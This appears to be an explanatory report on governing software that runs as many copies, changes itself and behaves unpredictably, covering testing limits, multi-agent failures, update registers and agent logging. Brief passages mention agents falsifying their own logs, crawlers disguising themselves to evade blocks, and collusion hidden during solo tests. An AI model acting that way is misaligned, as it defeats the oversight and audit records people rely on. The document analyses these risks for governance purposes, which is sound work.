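# Risk Governance for Distributed, Self-Modifying and Unpredictable Software

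## What risk governance is and which software strains it

Risk governance is the rules, institutions and routines people use to identify and assess risks, decide what to do about them, reduce them and monitor what remains. It involves companies, insurers, standards bodies, courts and the people at risk, as well as governments. A team led by the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn drew up the best-known general framework in 2005 for the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), an independent non-profit organisation.

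Many of today's safety rules were developed for physical products such as cars, medicines and machines. Software fits those rules well enough when one company makes it, somebody checks it, and customers then use the version that passed. But some software runs as many copies on machines with different owners, changes while it operates, and does things its makers had no practical way to predict.

### The governance cycle

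IRGC (2017) describes its risk governance framework as a cycle. In pre-assessment, the people involved define the risk, whom it affects and the limits of the problem. Experts then estimate how likely and how severe the harm could be, and social scientists find out what worries those who would bear it. The risk is then judged acceptable if it doesn't need to be reduced, tolerable if its benefits justify it once it has been reduced, and intolerable if no measure could make it worth taking. For tolerable risks, managers choose measures, carry them out and monitor the results, which feed back into the assessment. IRGC wants different people to be responsible for assessing and for deciding, to make both tasks more objective and accountable.

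The management of North Sea herring shows the cycle failing and then working. Regulators ignored signs of low stocks, and the fishery collapsed in 1975. They closed it, reopened it in 1981 and worked on assessing the stock continuously. When the warning signs returned in 1995, they quickly imposed quotas, involving the affected fishermen and companies in the decision, and by 2003 the stock had recovered without another closure. The recovery required a count of the fish and the authority to make boats catch fewer. For some software, regulators have no comparable count or authority. IRGC's *Risk Governance Deficits* (2010) lists common failures, including trouble recognising fundamental or rapid changes in systems and trouble assessing potential surprises.

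IRGC defines risk as uncertainty about, and severity of, the consequences of an activity for something people value. The EU's AI Act defines it more narrowly, in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The two definitions are nearly equivalent for road accidents. The difference matters when nobody can list the ways a system might fail, because a probability has to refer to a specified event.

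Treating harm as risk is also a choice, and it has critics. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, the law professor Margot Kaminski (2023) found lawmakers in the United States and the EU converging on risk regulation for AI. She objects that this approach tends to fix a technology so that people can use it, when sometimes they would do better not to. It also handles hard-to-count harms badly, can make political decisions look technical, and seldom compensates the injured. IRGC's cycle does let regulators reject a technology as "intolerable", though they have to be willing to use that category. Kaminski seems right about compensation, which liability law has to provide separately.

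### Four kinds of risk

Renn's *White Paper on Risk Governance* (2005) sorts risks by what people know and agree about them, and matches a strategy to each kind.

- **Simple risks** have obvious consequences, little remaining uncertainty and no real dispute about values. Car accidents are an example. Routine measures such as technical standards suit them. Simple does not mean small.
- **Complex risks** have many interacting causes that experts can, with effort, untangle, as in a large electricity grid. The strategy is to gather the best available science and to build margins into whatever might suffer the harm. Renn mentions safety factors of 10 to 100 for exposure at work and 100 to 1,000 for exposure of the public, along with backup devices of differing design.
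- **Uncertain risks** are those where the knowledge is missing, for example when somebody releases a new organism before anyone has fully assessed its effects. Here Renn recommends precaution: contain the hazard and move in small steps that managers can stop or reverse as they learn. He adds resilience, the capacity to cope with threats nobody identified in advance.
- **Ambiguous risks** divide people over what the facts mean or which values should count. Many opponents of genetically modified food doubted that rich countries needed it at all, and no toxicology result would have answered them. The strategy is to bring the disputing parties into the decision.

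Most real risks combine more than one of the four classes, and the boundaries between the classes are not settled. Aven and Renn (2020) re-examined them in *Some foundational issues related to risk governance and different types of risks* and proposed a modified scheme. Software that changes and surprises its makers mostly poses a mixture of complex and uncertain risks, because experts can model parts of it but have to learn the rest from experience. Renn's advice to take small, reversible steps is sensible here, but it requires someone who can see that a step is going wrong and reverse it.

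### What product rules take for granted

Regulators have tended to step in either before a new technology is sold or well after. Black and Murray (2019), in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, contrast radio with the telephone. Radio, which Marconi demonstrated in 1896, needed shared airwaves, and an international conference took it up in 1906. The US Congress did not regulate the telephone, which needed only copper wire, until 1910, though Bell had patented it in 1876. Today the usual reason for stepping in early is safety, which is why medicines and medical devices need approval before sale.

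Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system (the party that develops it and places it on the market) uses a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the legal requirements. The deployer (the party that uses the system in its own work) relies on the result.

A check of this kind works very well for a kettle. A kettle has a clear boundary and one manufacturer, and it will be the same kettle next year. If an inspector boils it a few hundred times in a laboratory, the results are a good guide to how it will behave in a kitchen. Each of these conditions fails for some software.

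*The object has a boundary and an owner.* Distributed software runs as parts or copies on many machines, often under different owners. Each running copy is called an instance, and a program may have one or millions. For products with long supply chains, EU law holds the producer of the final product responsible for everything inside it. The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) judged this adequate for the supply chains of the time, but suggested explicit duties of cooperation for more complicated ones.

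*The object stays the same after inspection.* Self-modifying software strains this assumption because it changes its code, weights (the learned numbers that determine how an AI model responds), memory or tools through its own operation. Medical regulation relies heavily on the assumption. *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) recounts how the US Food and Drug Administration built its frameworks for static devices. The AI Act's definition of an AI system does acknowledge that a system may adapt after deployment.

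Unpredictable software strains the assumption that tests show how a product will behave. Software is unpredictable when it behaves in ways that no feasible analysis or test before release would have revealed. This excludes faults that a little more testing would have caught, which are the result of carelessness, and ordinary product law can deal with them. The European Commission conceded that where nobody can fully determine a system's outcomes beforehand, the risk assessment made before sale may stop matching the product.

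Product law already has some means of dealing with all of these problems. EU producers who learn of a danger after sale must tell the authorities and act on it, and European railway law has a procedure for vehicles modified after certification.

### Scherer's early account

The American attorney Matthew Scherer described much of this problem in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), when few laws addressed AI. He began with how autonomy makes a program's behaviour harder to foresee. A program that searches far more options than a person can, without a person's habits of thought, will sometimes find solutions nobody expected, and designers have a commercial reason to want such solutions. If the program also learns after release, its behaviour depends partly on experiences its designers never saw. A court might treat those experiences as a superseding cause, an intervening event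 that frees the original actor from liability, which would leave the victim with no one to sue.

Scherer then distinguished a loss of local control, in which the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of general control, in which no human can. Speed alone may prevent intervention. Scherer pointed to trading systems that execute orders faster than anyone can react, and to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which interacting trading programs moved markets violently within a very short time.

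Scherer's remaining worry was about how people build AI. The work needs little visible infrastructure, whereas a nuclear plant is hard to hide. Contributors may also live far apart. Scherer looked up one day's activity in April 2015 on scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code, and found that nine users in at least four countries had made nineteen changes. Some gave no location. Components may come from teams that never coordinated, and the inner workings may stay secret. By contrast, a car has around 30,000 parts, but its makers, its suppliers and ordinary mechanics understand how they fit together.

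Scherer himself raised the main objection, which is that money and computing power favour big firms, so regulators might easily find the important developers after all. He cited Google's $500 million purchase of the AI company DeepMind in 2014. The objection is a good answer to the question of who builds AI, but it doesn't address where the copies run afterwards or what happens to them there. His evidence for unforeseeable behaviour was also weak, as he more or less admitted, because a chess program that plays a startling move is still only playing chess.

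### Five programs on three scales

All three properties come in degrees, and a program can rank high on one and low on another. The table gives rough ratings for typical versions of five programs. The last is an agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. This one also keeps notes from one task to the next.

| Program | Distributed | Self-modifying | Unpredictable in advance |
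|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet on one computer | Low: one file, one owner | Low: formulas change when a person edits them | Low: a person can recompute any cell |
| Automatically updated browser | Medium: a vast number of machines, one company sending updates | Medium: the code changes often, but the company writes each change | Low to medium: it meets web pages nobody tested |
| Trading system | Low to medium: one firm runs it, in a market full of rival systems | Low to medium: some versions adjust their settings to market data | High when it interacts with other systems |
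| Blockchain program | High: many independent operators each run it | Low: balances change, the code usually does not | Medium: anyone can read it, but other programs may use it in untried combinations |
| Agent with lasting memory | Medium to high: many instances, often in different organisations | High: notes and tools change as it works | High: tasks and surroundings are open-ended |

How distributed a program is depends less on how many machines run it than on who can change it on those machines. A browser's maker can send a correction to nearly every copy. Updates can also disable hardware. According to the European Commission, a smartphone producer used one in 2017 to cut the battery capacity of recalled phones to zero so that owners would stop using them. No one can correct or disable a typical blockchain program this way unless its developers built in a means of doing so.

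The important question about self-modification is who writes and who reviews each change. A browser company can test an update before releasing it, but an agent writes its own notes from whatever it comes across, and there may be no reviewer. Those notes can change the agent's behavior while its weights stay frozen, so comparing the model file before and after would show no difference.

The trading system shows that a program's unpredictability can come from the other systems it interacts with. A firm can test its own code thoroughly and still not know how it will behave alongside competitors' systems that the firm has never seen.

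### Random, opaque and malicious are different things

Unpredictability is different from randomness. The operator of a lottery machine can calculate the odds exactly and budget for the prizes, even though each draw is random. A program can also surprise its author without any randomness. Scherer's best example is C-Path, a machine-learning program for studying cancer tissue. It found that the tissue surrounding a breast tumour predicted the patient's prognosis better than the cancer cells themselves, contrary to prevailing medical opinion.

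Opacity means that people cannot trace how a system reached its result, which is different from being unable to predict that result. A pocket calculator is opaque to almost everyone who owns one, yet it behaves as they expect. A blockchain program may have public code and still do something its developers did not expect once other programs start calling it. Opacity mostly causes problems after a failure, when investigators try to explain what happened.

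Software can behave unpredictably without ill will. Scherer borrows an example from a standard AI textbook, in which a system with the goal of minimising human suffering eliminates humans because that leaves no one to suffer. The danger is that the system pursues its goal regardless of what its designers meant. Human attackers are also a real danger, but defenders can reason about their aims.

### Why the combination is harder

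Regulators can still oversee software that has only one of these properties. If a program is distributed but every copy is identical, an inspector can examine one copy and learn about the rest. If a program modifies itself but runs on only one machine, its owner can examine it again after it changes. If a program is unpredictable but fixed, everyone who runs it can learn from a single reported failure.

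Each of these remedies depends on conditions that the other problems can remove. Once copies of a program change separately, they are no longer identical. If an agent can add or drop each of ten tools independently, it has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of tools, before counting anything in its memory, and a test of one set is weak evidence about the other 1,023. If its behaviour is also unpredictable, nobody can say beforehand which sets should be tested. Re-examining the software then means finding thousands of instances on other people's machines, each of which may have changed again by the time the inspector has finished. The European Commission warned of a similar problem in liability law, where the "combined effect" of AI's features could make it harder to compensate victims who deserve it.

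Renn's small, reversible steps face the same difficulty. A company can apply a change to a hundred instances and wait to see the effects, but if those instances then develop differently from one another, the trial becomes less and less useful for predicting how the next thousand will respond. Reversing the change also requires a record of each instance's earlier state.

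## What can and cannot be predicted before release

Regulators who approve a product before sale assume that it will keep behaving as it did during examination. For software, this assumption can fail for three unrelated reasons. No general procedure can determine from a program's code what it will do, tests cannot demonstrate a very low failure rate in the time available, and programs that behave well individually can cause damage when they interact.

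### Reading the code

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a general limit on what anyone can determine about a program by reading its code. Rice's theorem concerns what a program does when it runs, such as whether it will ever delete a file. It does not cover how the code is written, so anyone can still check whether the code contains the word "delete". If some programs have a given behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has it. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable.

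Fred Cohen (1984) showed in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that no one can write a perfect virus detector, where a virus is a program that copies itself, perhaps in altered form, into other programs. An attacker can defeat any detector by writing a program that runs the detector on its own code and does the opposite of what the detector predicts. If the verdict is "virus", the program does nothing, so it isn't a virus. If the verdict is "clean", the program infects other programs, so it is one.

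David Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* proves that perfect virus detection is impossible even if the attacker has no copy of the detector. The proof starts from Alan Turing's result of the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Evans takes any program P and attaches an infection routine to the end of it. The routine runs only if P finishes, so a perfect virus detector would also reveal whether P finishes, which Turing had shown to be impossible. P itself might infect something before it finishes, so Evans first redirects everything P writes to temporary copies of the files, which the computer then discards. Much the same argument works if the attached routine empties a bank account instead.

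Cohen also proved that no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether an altered version still behaves like the original, which matters more for self-modifying software. He again imagined a perfect checker and wrote two programs that each use it to compare the pair. If it finds them equivalent, one prints 1 and the other prints 0; if it finds them different, neither prints anything and they behave identically, so the checker is wrong either way. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur also include detecting hidden behaviour that waits for a trigger among the undecidable problems of malware analysis.

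These theorems rule out only a checker that always finishes and is right about every program. Checkers that are right about most programs remain possible. Cohen pointed out that any particular virus can be caught. His example was a virus whose first line is 1234567, which a defender can find by searching for that line, although the attacker can then change it to 123456. Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle someone could work through every state a machine can be in. This is impractical because a machine with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, a number more than 39,000 digits long.

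A more useful approach is to stop accepting arbitrary programs. A checker can approve only programs it can prove safe and reject the rest, including some that are harmless. Developers can write in restricted languages that rule out certain errors, or supply a proof with the code, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Johnson and Butler of NASA argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is feasible only when engineers have designed the system with it in mind. A regulator can therefore require proof despite Rice's theorem, but some developers will have to build their software differently to provide it.

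A neural network with fixed weights that runs for a set number of steps always finishes, and in principle a tester could try every input. The main difficulty is the number of inputs, which is far too large, rather than the theorem. An agent that writes and runs its own code is a general program, so the theorem applies to it in full.

In both cases, somebody also has to define the forbidden behaviour. Evans mentions a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages. Proof cannot settle whether it is malware, an ad blocker the owner wanted, or a nuisance the owner accepted in return for something else.

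### Counting the failures

A tester can ignore the code and watch what the program does. This avoids the logical problem with analyzing code, but a run of successful tests proves little about how the program will behave after release.

Suppose a program fails with probability p each time someone uses it. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the true failure probability is below p, a tester needs a run so long that a program as bad as p would get through it at most 5% of the time:

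(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1 in 10,000, the numerator is −2.9957 and the denominator is −0.000100005, so n is 29,956, or about 30,000 tests without a failure. For small p, n is close to 3/p.

| Failure probability to rule out | Failure-free tests needed | Time at one test a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 hours |
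| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 5 weeks |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 95 years |

If the program fails once during the 30,000 tests, the tester needs about 47,000 tests in total, with no further failures, to make the same claim. If the developer fixes the fault, the result is a new program that needs its own tests.

A 1 in 10,000 chance of failure may be acceptable for an office program, but not for aircraft controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in about 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take more than 1.1 million years with a single test copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

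Butler and Finelli also considered shortcuts, including fixing each fault as it appears, plotting how fast the failure rate falls, and extending the line. They tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. The method would save some time, but not nearly enough. The fitted line showed that the program would need 23 corrections to reach the target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

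They found one exception, for software that rarely has to act and that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough even for the one-in-a-billion target. An emergency shutdown program might come close to this, but a flight controller can't because it handles ten or more inputs a second.

Ten million copies of a distributed program, running day and night, would accumulate Butler and Finelli's 10 billion hours in six weeks. This could be another exception only if the copies were identical and someone learned of every failure. The test would also take place on the public, after release.

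*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, applied the failure-free formula to deaths caused by driverless cars, treating each mile as one test. Human drivers in the United States were then causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years.

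That is the easier case because it assumes a perfect record. Showing that the cars have 20% fewer fatal accidents than people would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet, and showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Injuries are more common than deaths, so Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing a 20% improvement in injuries would take far less driving, about 161 million miles.

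Waymo, an American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. An independent study of about 50 million miles also found a much lower crash rate, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). This is strong evidence of fewer injuries, because a large improvement takes fewer miles to detect than a small one.

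Waymo's figure is much weaker evidence about deaths. The 275 million miles must be driven without a death and by one unchanged program, whereas Waymo's figure is a running total from a service that has expanded over the years. Its cars also keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), while the 1.09 figure covers every kind of road in the country.

The safety engineer Peter Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, answered a colleague who called the RAND report dated by saying that its questions and calculations still hold. He is right about the mathematics, but fleets have since grown large enough to drive the miles those calculations require, and they reached that size only by carrying passengers.

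### Three assumptions behind the numbers

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the software stays the same. A tester can satisfy all three assumptions for a simple program in a laboratory, but each may fail for distributed software that modifies itself.

Test results aren't independent when one failure makes the next more likely. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several ways this happens. A first error can corrupt a program's internal state and cause later errors. An aircraft that meets one pocket of turbulence will probably meet more. Inputs that cause failures tend to lie close together, so a system that meets one may keep meeting others for some time. Thirty thousand tests that are all variations on a few hundred situations then provide much less evidence than thirty thousand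 independent tests. Copies of a program aren't independent either. A fault triggered by a certain date will affect every copy on the same day, and running a million copies without failure the day before would not reveal it.

Assuming that tests are independent makes an assessment too optimistic only in some cases, which Salako and Zhao identify. They also found cases in which a perfect record should give an assessor less confidence than a record with a few failures, presumably because scattered failures suggest that the tests differed from one another.

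The second assumption is that test inputs come in the same proportions as inputs in real use. A program that handles a million ordinary requests may fail on the first one typed in another alphabet. Testers can correct for this if they know who the users will be, but they don't know that for an agent that people can apply to almost any task.

Butler and Finelli assumed a constant chance of failure and dealt with the alternative in a footnote. If the chance changes as the system runs, testers must estimate it separately for every moment that matters, each time putting the system into a state typical of that moment. They called it unrealistic to expect this to work when estimating a constant chance was already intractable. An agent that keeps notes has the same problem, because it starts its hundredth task with a different memory than its first. How much old test evidence remains valid after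 a change is a separate and difficult question.

### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Engineers have long tried to get round the limits of testing by combining several versions of a program. For example, three teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all three versions and uses the majority answer. If each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs and the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Testers could measure each version's failure rate in reasonable time and use it to calculate the failure rate of the whole system.

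Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few years of testing cannot rule out shared failures in better software. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, and a reliability estimate that assumed independence could be hundreds of times too optimistic.

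The failures in that experiment came from programming mistakes. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers had pricing programs that worked exactly as their owners wanted and still produced absurd prices. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on fly development, on sale for more than $1.7 million and $2.1 million. He watched the prices for several days and worked out the rules behind them. The first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't have the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy if an order came in.

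If the second seller's price is P, the first sets its price at 0.9983 × P. The second then raises its price to 1.270589 × 0.9983 × P, which is 1.2684 × P. Prices rose by about 27% a cycle, and at roughly one cycle a day, they doubled every three days. A book that starts at $100 under these rules passes $1 million in 39 cycles. The more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93 before someone intervened.

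Either program would have passed a sensible test. A developer who ran it against last year's prices would have seen reasonable results, because those prices don't change in response to the program. The fault is in the combination, since prices climb whenever the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1, and neither seller knew the other's multiplier. The number of combinations grows quickly with more programs. A hundred programs make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Johnson and Butler therefore expect accurate reliability analysis only where few components interact, and in simple ways.

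Lewis Hammond and colleagues, in their 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of interacting AI agents by what the agents are trying to achieve:

- **Miscoordination** happens when agents want the same thing and still get in each other's way. Two delivery robots that meet in a corridor may both step aside in the same direction, again and again.
- **Conflict** happens when their goals differ and they fail to reach an arrangement that would suit them all better. Purchasing agents for two hospitals might outbid each other until both have overpaid.
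- **Collusion** is cooperation that people don't want. Pricing agents might learn to keep prices high without any instruction to do so.

A collusive agent can appear well behaved when tested alone because it has no other agent to collude with. The report's three failures are a useful checklist for deciding what to test in groups, though real cases don't always fit them. The booksellers were rivals, but neither was trying to harm the other or to raise prices jointly. Their case is closer to what the report calls destabilising dynamics, one of seven risk factors it lists alongside the three failures. The stock market crash of 2010 also involved a feedback loop, but among many more programs.

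### Assessing without probabilities

An assessor who can't estimate how often a system will fail can still estimate how bad a failure could be. That depends on which accounts the system can spend from, which files it can change, and which machines it can command. Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances of a purchasing agent and each can spend $200 a day. The most they can waste is $200,000 a day, or $1 million if nobody notices for five days. The assessor can calculate this without knowing how the agent works, but should assume that all the instances fail at once, because copies of one model share its faults.

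The list of what a system can reach has to include indirect routes. An agent that can't make payments but can email the accounts department has some access to money.

Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind the 27-version experiment, later developed a method of finding hazards that doesn't depend on failure rates. She called it System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It treats accidents as a problem of control, which may occur even when every part works. The analysts proceed in four steps:

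1. They list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, which is a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back.
3. They go through each command and ask when it would be unsafe. A controller may fail to give a command that is needed or give one that does harm. It may also act too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or go on too long.
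4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about, for instance through missing or misleading feedback.

In the booksellers' case, the loss is a missed sale or a ridiculous price. The pricing program is the controller, its only command is "set price", and its only feedback is the rival's price. At the third step, an analyst would ask when raising the price does harm, and one obvious answer is when the price is already far above what any customer would pay. At the fourth step, the analyst would find that the program has no information about customers and that the rival's price may itself be a response to the program's own. The analyst can then recommend a maximum price, or a person who approves anything above $500, without estimating how likely the spiral is.

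System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) depends on an accurate and complete diagram of how the system is controlled. If an agent acquires a new tool after the analysis, it can issue commands that nobody has analysed. The method also doesn't rank hazards by likelihood, so a cautious team can end up with a very long list.

Scenarios help teams consider the parts of a system's surroundings that diagrams leave out. Kyle Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024) recommends mapping and simulating scenarios for harms that come from feedback between AI systems and society, such as competitors rushing out untested products because their rivals are doing so. A team might ask what would happen if every large firm in a market used the same agent, or if a supplier withdrew the model overnight. The exercise can expose a missing safeguard, but it doesn't show how likely a scenario is, and people will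 leave out whatever they can't imagine.

The remaining option is to prove something about the enclosure a program runs in instead of the program itself. In an example from Evans's proof, a wrapper redirects everything a program writes to temporary copies, so the program can't infect any permanent file, whatever its code contains. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the engineers have to verify only the wrapper, which is small, fixed and written by them. The program inside may be unpredictable and even rewrite itself, provided it can't alter or bypass the wrapper.

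The same idea appears in safety engineering. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote template safety arguments for autonomous systems with machine-learning parts. These arguments include a monitor made up of separate guards for the system's environment, health and behaviour. Such a guard can be much simpler than the system it monitors.

### Are such bounds too coarse?

Critics can object that worst-case bounds are useless in practice. A careful agent and a reckless one get the same bound if they have the same access, and the worst case for anything connected to the internet is enormous. An enclosure tight enough to guarantee safety may also stop the program from doing its job. Evans concedes that his wrapper would make a poor antivirus product, because useful programs need to save files. Cohen (1984) found the same problem with restricting how far information can travel between users.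 Precise restrictions were intractable, and imprecise ones made a system less and less usable.

A loose bound can be enough to settle a decision. If a company can afford to lose $200,000 a day, it can run the purchasing agents without knowing how often they fail. If it can't, it can lower the limit to $20 the same day, much faster than it could run 30,000 tests. Enclosures can also be selective. Evans suggests letting programs make some kinds of changes to files but not others. Experience under a tight bound can then justify loosening it, and Renn similarly recommends small, reversible steps for uncertain risks. If the worst case remains intolerable however engineers restrict access, that is a reason not to release the system.

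This reply works well for money, files and machines, which engineers can count and restrict access to. It works less well for an agent whose job is to advise or persuade people, because no wrapper limits what they do with its advice. It also works less well when programs interact. Each bookseller's program only changed the price of one book, as it was allowed to do, so limiting what each program could access would not have stopped the price spiral. A maximum price would have, but somebody first had to realise that prices could keep rising.

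## Recording what is running, where, and in which version

Suppose the company in the earlier example, with its 1,000 purchasing agents, learns from the supplier that version 4.2 sometimes pays an invoice twice. The company has to find out which instances run version 4.2, which machines they are on and who has the authority to change them. Without a record of this, it must either stop all 1,000 or let the faulty ones keep running.

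Every later step in governing the software depends on the same record. A reviewer can't judge a change without knowing what the program was like before. Test results apply to a particular version, so someone has to match them to the copies in use. A court deciding who should pay for the double invoices needs to know who was running the agent that day.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program. The Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024), which aims to make digital products more secure, requires manufacturers to draw one up in a common machine-readable format. Manufacturers can keep the list private, but must give it to market surveillance authorities on reasoned request (see the reference entry *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*). The Act also covers software sold on its own, so Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under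 EU Law*, expect it to apply to many AI agents that the AI Act doesn't class as high-risk.

These lists are most useful when someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, because a manufacturer can search them for every affected product. However, the Act only requires the lists to cover top-level dependencies, the components a program uses directly. If a payment program uses a web library that uses a compression library, the program's list can stop at the web library. Someone searching for the compression library would then miss the payment program.

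A bill of materials describes the program as the manufacturer shipped it, but many agents fetch components while they run. Of the 30 prominent products examined in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Such a tool may run on another company's server, where its owner can change it without altering any file on the agent's machine.

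Even a component's name may not identify which version is running. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, used an OpenAI model to measure how much texts differed, but could find no dated version of the model to cite. Anyone who repeats the measurement later may be using a different model with the same name. Tallam saved the model's original output so that others could at least detect a change. Companies that rely on hosted models and tools can similarly log what each component returned when the agent used it.

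### Identification numbers for vehicles

Vehicle law goes further because it requires manufacturers to track updates after sale. Many countries share vehicle rules drafted at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). One of these, *UN Regulation No. 156* (2021), applies to cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that can receive software updates.

Under this regulation, a manufacturer can give an identification number, the RXSWIN, to the software that matters for a particular approval. The X stands for the number of the vehicle regulation, such as 79 for steering. An inspector can read the RXSWIN through the diagnostic port, the socket that garages plug their equipment into. A manufacturer that doesn't store the number in the vehicle must declare the software versions to the approval authority and make them readable through the port.

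The number means little without the manufacturer's register, which lists the relevant software for each RXSWIN before and after every update, with version numbers and data for checking that nobody has altered the files. This data is often a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that almost certainly changes if the file does. The manufacturer also records the purpose of each update, the systems it may affect, the vehicles due to receive it and whether the update is compatible with their last known configuration.

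The inspector needs the register because the RXSWIN changes only when an update requires a new or extended approval. Two cars with the same RXSWIN may therefore run slightly different software.

The regulation also requires a software update management system, meaning the manufacturer's procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates. An approval authority certifies these procedures for up to three years. In Britain, certification involves an audit and interviews, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. In the EU, according to the agency, the rules have since July 2026 covered new complete vehicles whose manufacturers issue updates after registration that affect approved characteristics.

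Governments are extending the scheme. *UN R156*, from the vehicle-rule tracker GlobalAutoRegs, lists adopted amendments that require an RXSWIN for every regulation assessed when registered vehicles are updated, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a May 2026 proposal to add software identification to thirteen regulations, including those on braking and steering.

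A car's "last known configuration" may be out of date, because the car may have missed an update or its owner may have modified it since the manufacturer last received data from it. The scheme still works fairly well because one company writes the updates and an inspector can examine the car. It would also suit an automatically updated browser, but not an agent that adds to its own notes every few minutes, which changes too often for somebody to issue a new number each time.

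### Identifying agents

When an agent visits a website, it usually sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the program. Website operators can also see the network address it connects from. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 products publish stable strings and addresses that operators can check. Six use strings resembling those of the Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses, so they look like people browsing.

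A user-agent string is easy to forge because anyone can type it. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the Index to offer stronger proof, a digital signature on each request. The agent signs with a secret key that OpenAI holds, and the website's operator checks the signature with a matching public key that OpenAI publishes. Someone without the secret key can't produce a valid signature.

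The signature shows that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not which version sent it, what was in its memory or which customer gave the order. To trace those details, the provider would need to give each instance its own identifier and link it to internal records. If the provider keeps the link private, a website can report a misbehaving instance without learning the customer's name.

Companies that identify their agents honestly also risk losing access, because websites can block agents they recognise. Perplexity, an AI search company, publishes user-agent strings, but the internet company Cloudflare documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic signatures to get round blocks. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. If identification remains voluntary, companies that hide their agents will often get better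 access than those that don't.

A register of agents has a similar problem, since it contains only those that someone has registered. An employee who installs an agent on a work laptop may not tell the employer, let alone a regulator.

Copies of open-weight models are even harder to trace. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't see where the copies run, and users can rename or retrain them. A hash can confirm that a file is an exact copy, but changing a single weight produces a different hash. Regulators can require records from a bank or hospital that uses a copy, but they have no practical way to count the copies on private computers.

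### Action logs

An action log records each step an agent took, including the tools it used, the data it sent and what came back. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs that allow authorities to trace events after sale. Nannini and colleagues argue that a log should also record human oversight: the action the agent proposed, the notice sent to the responsible person, that person's decision and reasons, and the result. In the double-payment case, such a log would show whether anyone approved the second payment.

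In practice, the provider, the deployer or both may hold the log. Ten of the 30 products in the Index show detailed traces of the agent's actions, and six show only summarised reasoning. Twelve either have no usage monitoring or only notify users who reach a usage limit.

An agent that can write to its own log may delete or falsify entries, so the logging program should run outside the agent's control, like the wrapper in Evans's proof. When one company's agent gives a task to another company's agent, each company's log covers only part of the work, and investigators can't join the two logs unless both record the same task number. Investigators also can't rely on a log of actions to explain why an agent behaved differently from one day to the next, because the reason may be something stored in its memory.

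### Five layers that can change

A version number identifies the code, which may stay the same while an agent's behaviour changes. Tallam divides an agent into five layers and asks how easily people can inspect each one and undo changes to it. Tallam combines these judgements into a rough score for how hard the layer is to govern:

score = (rate of change × effect on behaviour × (1 − reversibility)) / (ease of inspection + 0.05)

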